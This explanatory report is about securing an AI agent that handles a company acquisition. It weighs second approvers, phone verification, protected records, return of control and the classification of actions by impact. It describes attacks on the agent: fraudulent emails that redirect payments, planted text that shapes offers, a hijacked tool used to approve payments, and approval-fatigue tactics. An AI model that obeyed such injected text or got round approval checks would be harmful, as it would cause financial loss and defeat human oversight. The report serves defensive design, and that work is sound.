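A second approver sounds like a strong protection, but may add little. If two people each had an independent 13.6% chance of catching the fraud, as in Anthropic's experiment, the chance that at least one would catch it is:

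1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 0.25

A second approver may add little protection if both people read the same summary, because whatever persuades the first will probably persuade the second. Each may also assume that the other has checked the account number. A second approver is more useful with a different job, such as finding the shareholder's original form and comparing the account numbers without the agent's help.

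A phone call lets the employee check the account number with the shareholder, who knows the correct one. The employee has to take the phone number from Harrow's older records, since the number in the email may belong to the fraudster. Replying to the email would be worse than useless if the fraudster controlled the thread. The law firm in the 2022 case reportedly made that mistake. Harrow's employee should also ask the shareholder to read out the account number, because a busy person might agree to a wrong number if the employee read it to them.

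Software can check a payment against a protected record without relying on anyone's attention. It stops the payment if the details differ, whatever the email contains and however many prompts the treasurer has already seen that day. But shareholders sometimes change banks, so Harrow needs a safe way to update the record. An employee could phone the shareholder, and a second person could approve the change after reading a note of the call. The agent would have no permission to edit the record or the note.

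Harrow could also remove the agent's number from the process. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human check in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user confirms the agent's proposed action. In the other, called return of control, a person can change the details before the action runs. Harrow's treasurer could use return of control to enter the account number from the protected record instead of approving the one the agent filled in.

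Even an untampered activity log is not an independent check on the payment. The guidance co-written by the Australian Signals Directorate describes an invented procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes control of a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did carry out the actions. Harrow's log could likewise show an authorised agent making an approved payment to the wrong account.

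### Which actions need approval?

If Harrow's agent asked before opening each of the 6,000 documents in the data room, and each decision took eight seconds, staff would spend over 13 hours on approvals. They would also have to handle any false alarms from a guard. By the time the agent proposed something dangerous, they would have approved thousands of harmless requests. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

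Checking account numbers by phone takes longer but gives much more protection. If Brightwell had 30 shareholders and each call took ten minutes, Harrow could check every account number for the $120 million purchase in five hours.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and how easily someone could reverse them. A person should approve high-impact actions before they happen, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. If the agent decided, injected text that influenced its actions could also lead it to skip the approval step.

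For Harrow, that would mean letting the agent open data-room files and save drafts without asking, because staff can delete a bad draft. An email to Brightwell needs approval because Harrow can't take back what the recipient has read. The approval screen should show the full text, all the recipients and any attachments, not a summary by the agent. Payments and changes to the bank-account record need both approval and an independent check.

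Other actions, such as opening the valuation memo during contract review, should have a "never" rule, so that the software refuses without asking for approval. If it asked, an attacker could invent a plausible reason, and a tired analyst might accept it.

Even supporters of fewer approval prompts keep some human review. Anthropic advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. Harrow's agent could similarly work on internal drafts without interruption but stop for approval before sending anything outside the company.

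The six agencies also want ways to interrupt an agent while it works, and to audit and reverse its actions afterwards. Harrow should keep earlier versions of files and database entries so that it can restore them if an agent changes them incorrectly. It can't undo the leak of a price limit. A bank may be able to recall a payment, but the money may already be gone.

For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement between several agents as well as human approval. Requiring agreement could catch a random mistake by one agent, but it would do less against the fraudster's email if every agent read it and had no other source for the account number.

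Besides approval steps, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this would rule out Harrow's agent, since the data room is confidential and the purchase costs $120 million. Law firms and dealmakers already use AI for such work, so many of them evidently accept more risk than the agencies advise.

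Official standards for approval steps are still developing. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST asked for information on securing AI agents, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) was among those that responded. NIST was collecting advice, so its request doesn't specify which actions need approval at a company like Harrow.

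Harrow can also use independent information in its negotiations. A lawyer reviewing a $134 million offer might not notice that planted text had influenced it. The approval screen could show the last offer the team authorised, say $122 million, from a record the agent can't edit. The lawyer would then see the $12 million difference before the email went out and could ask the deal team whether anyone had agreed to it.
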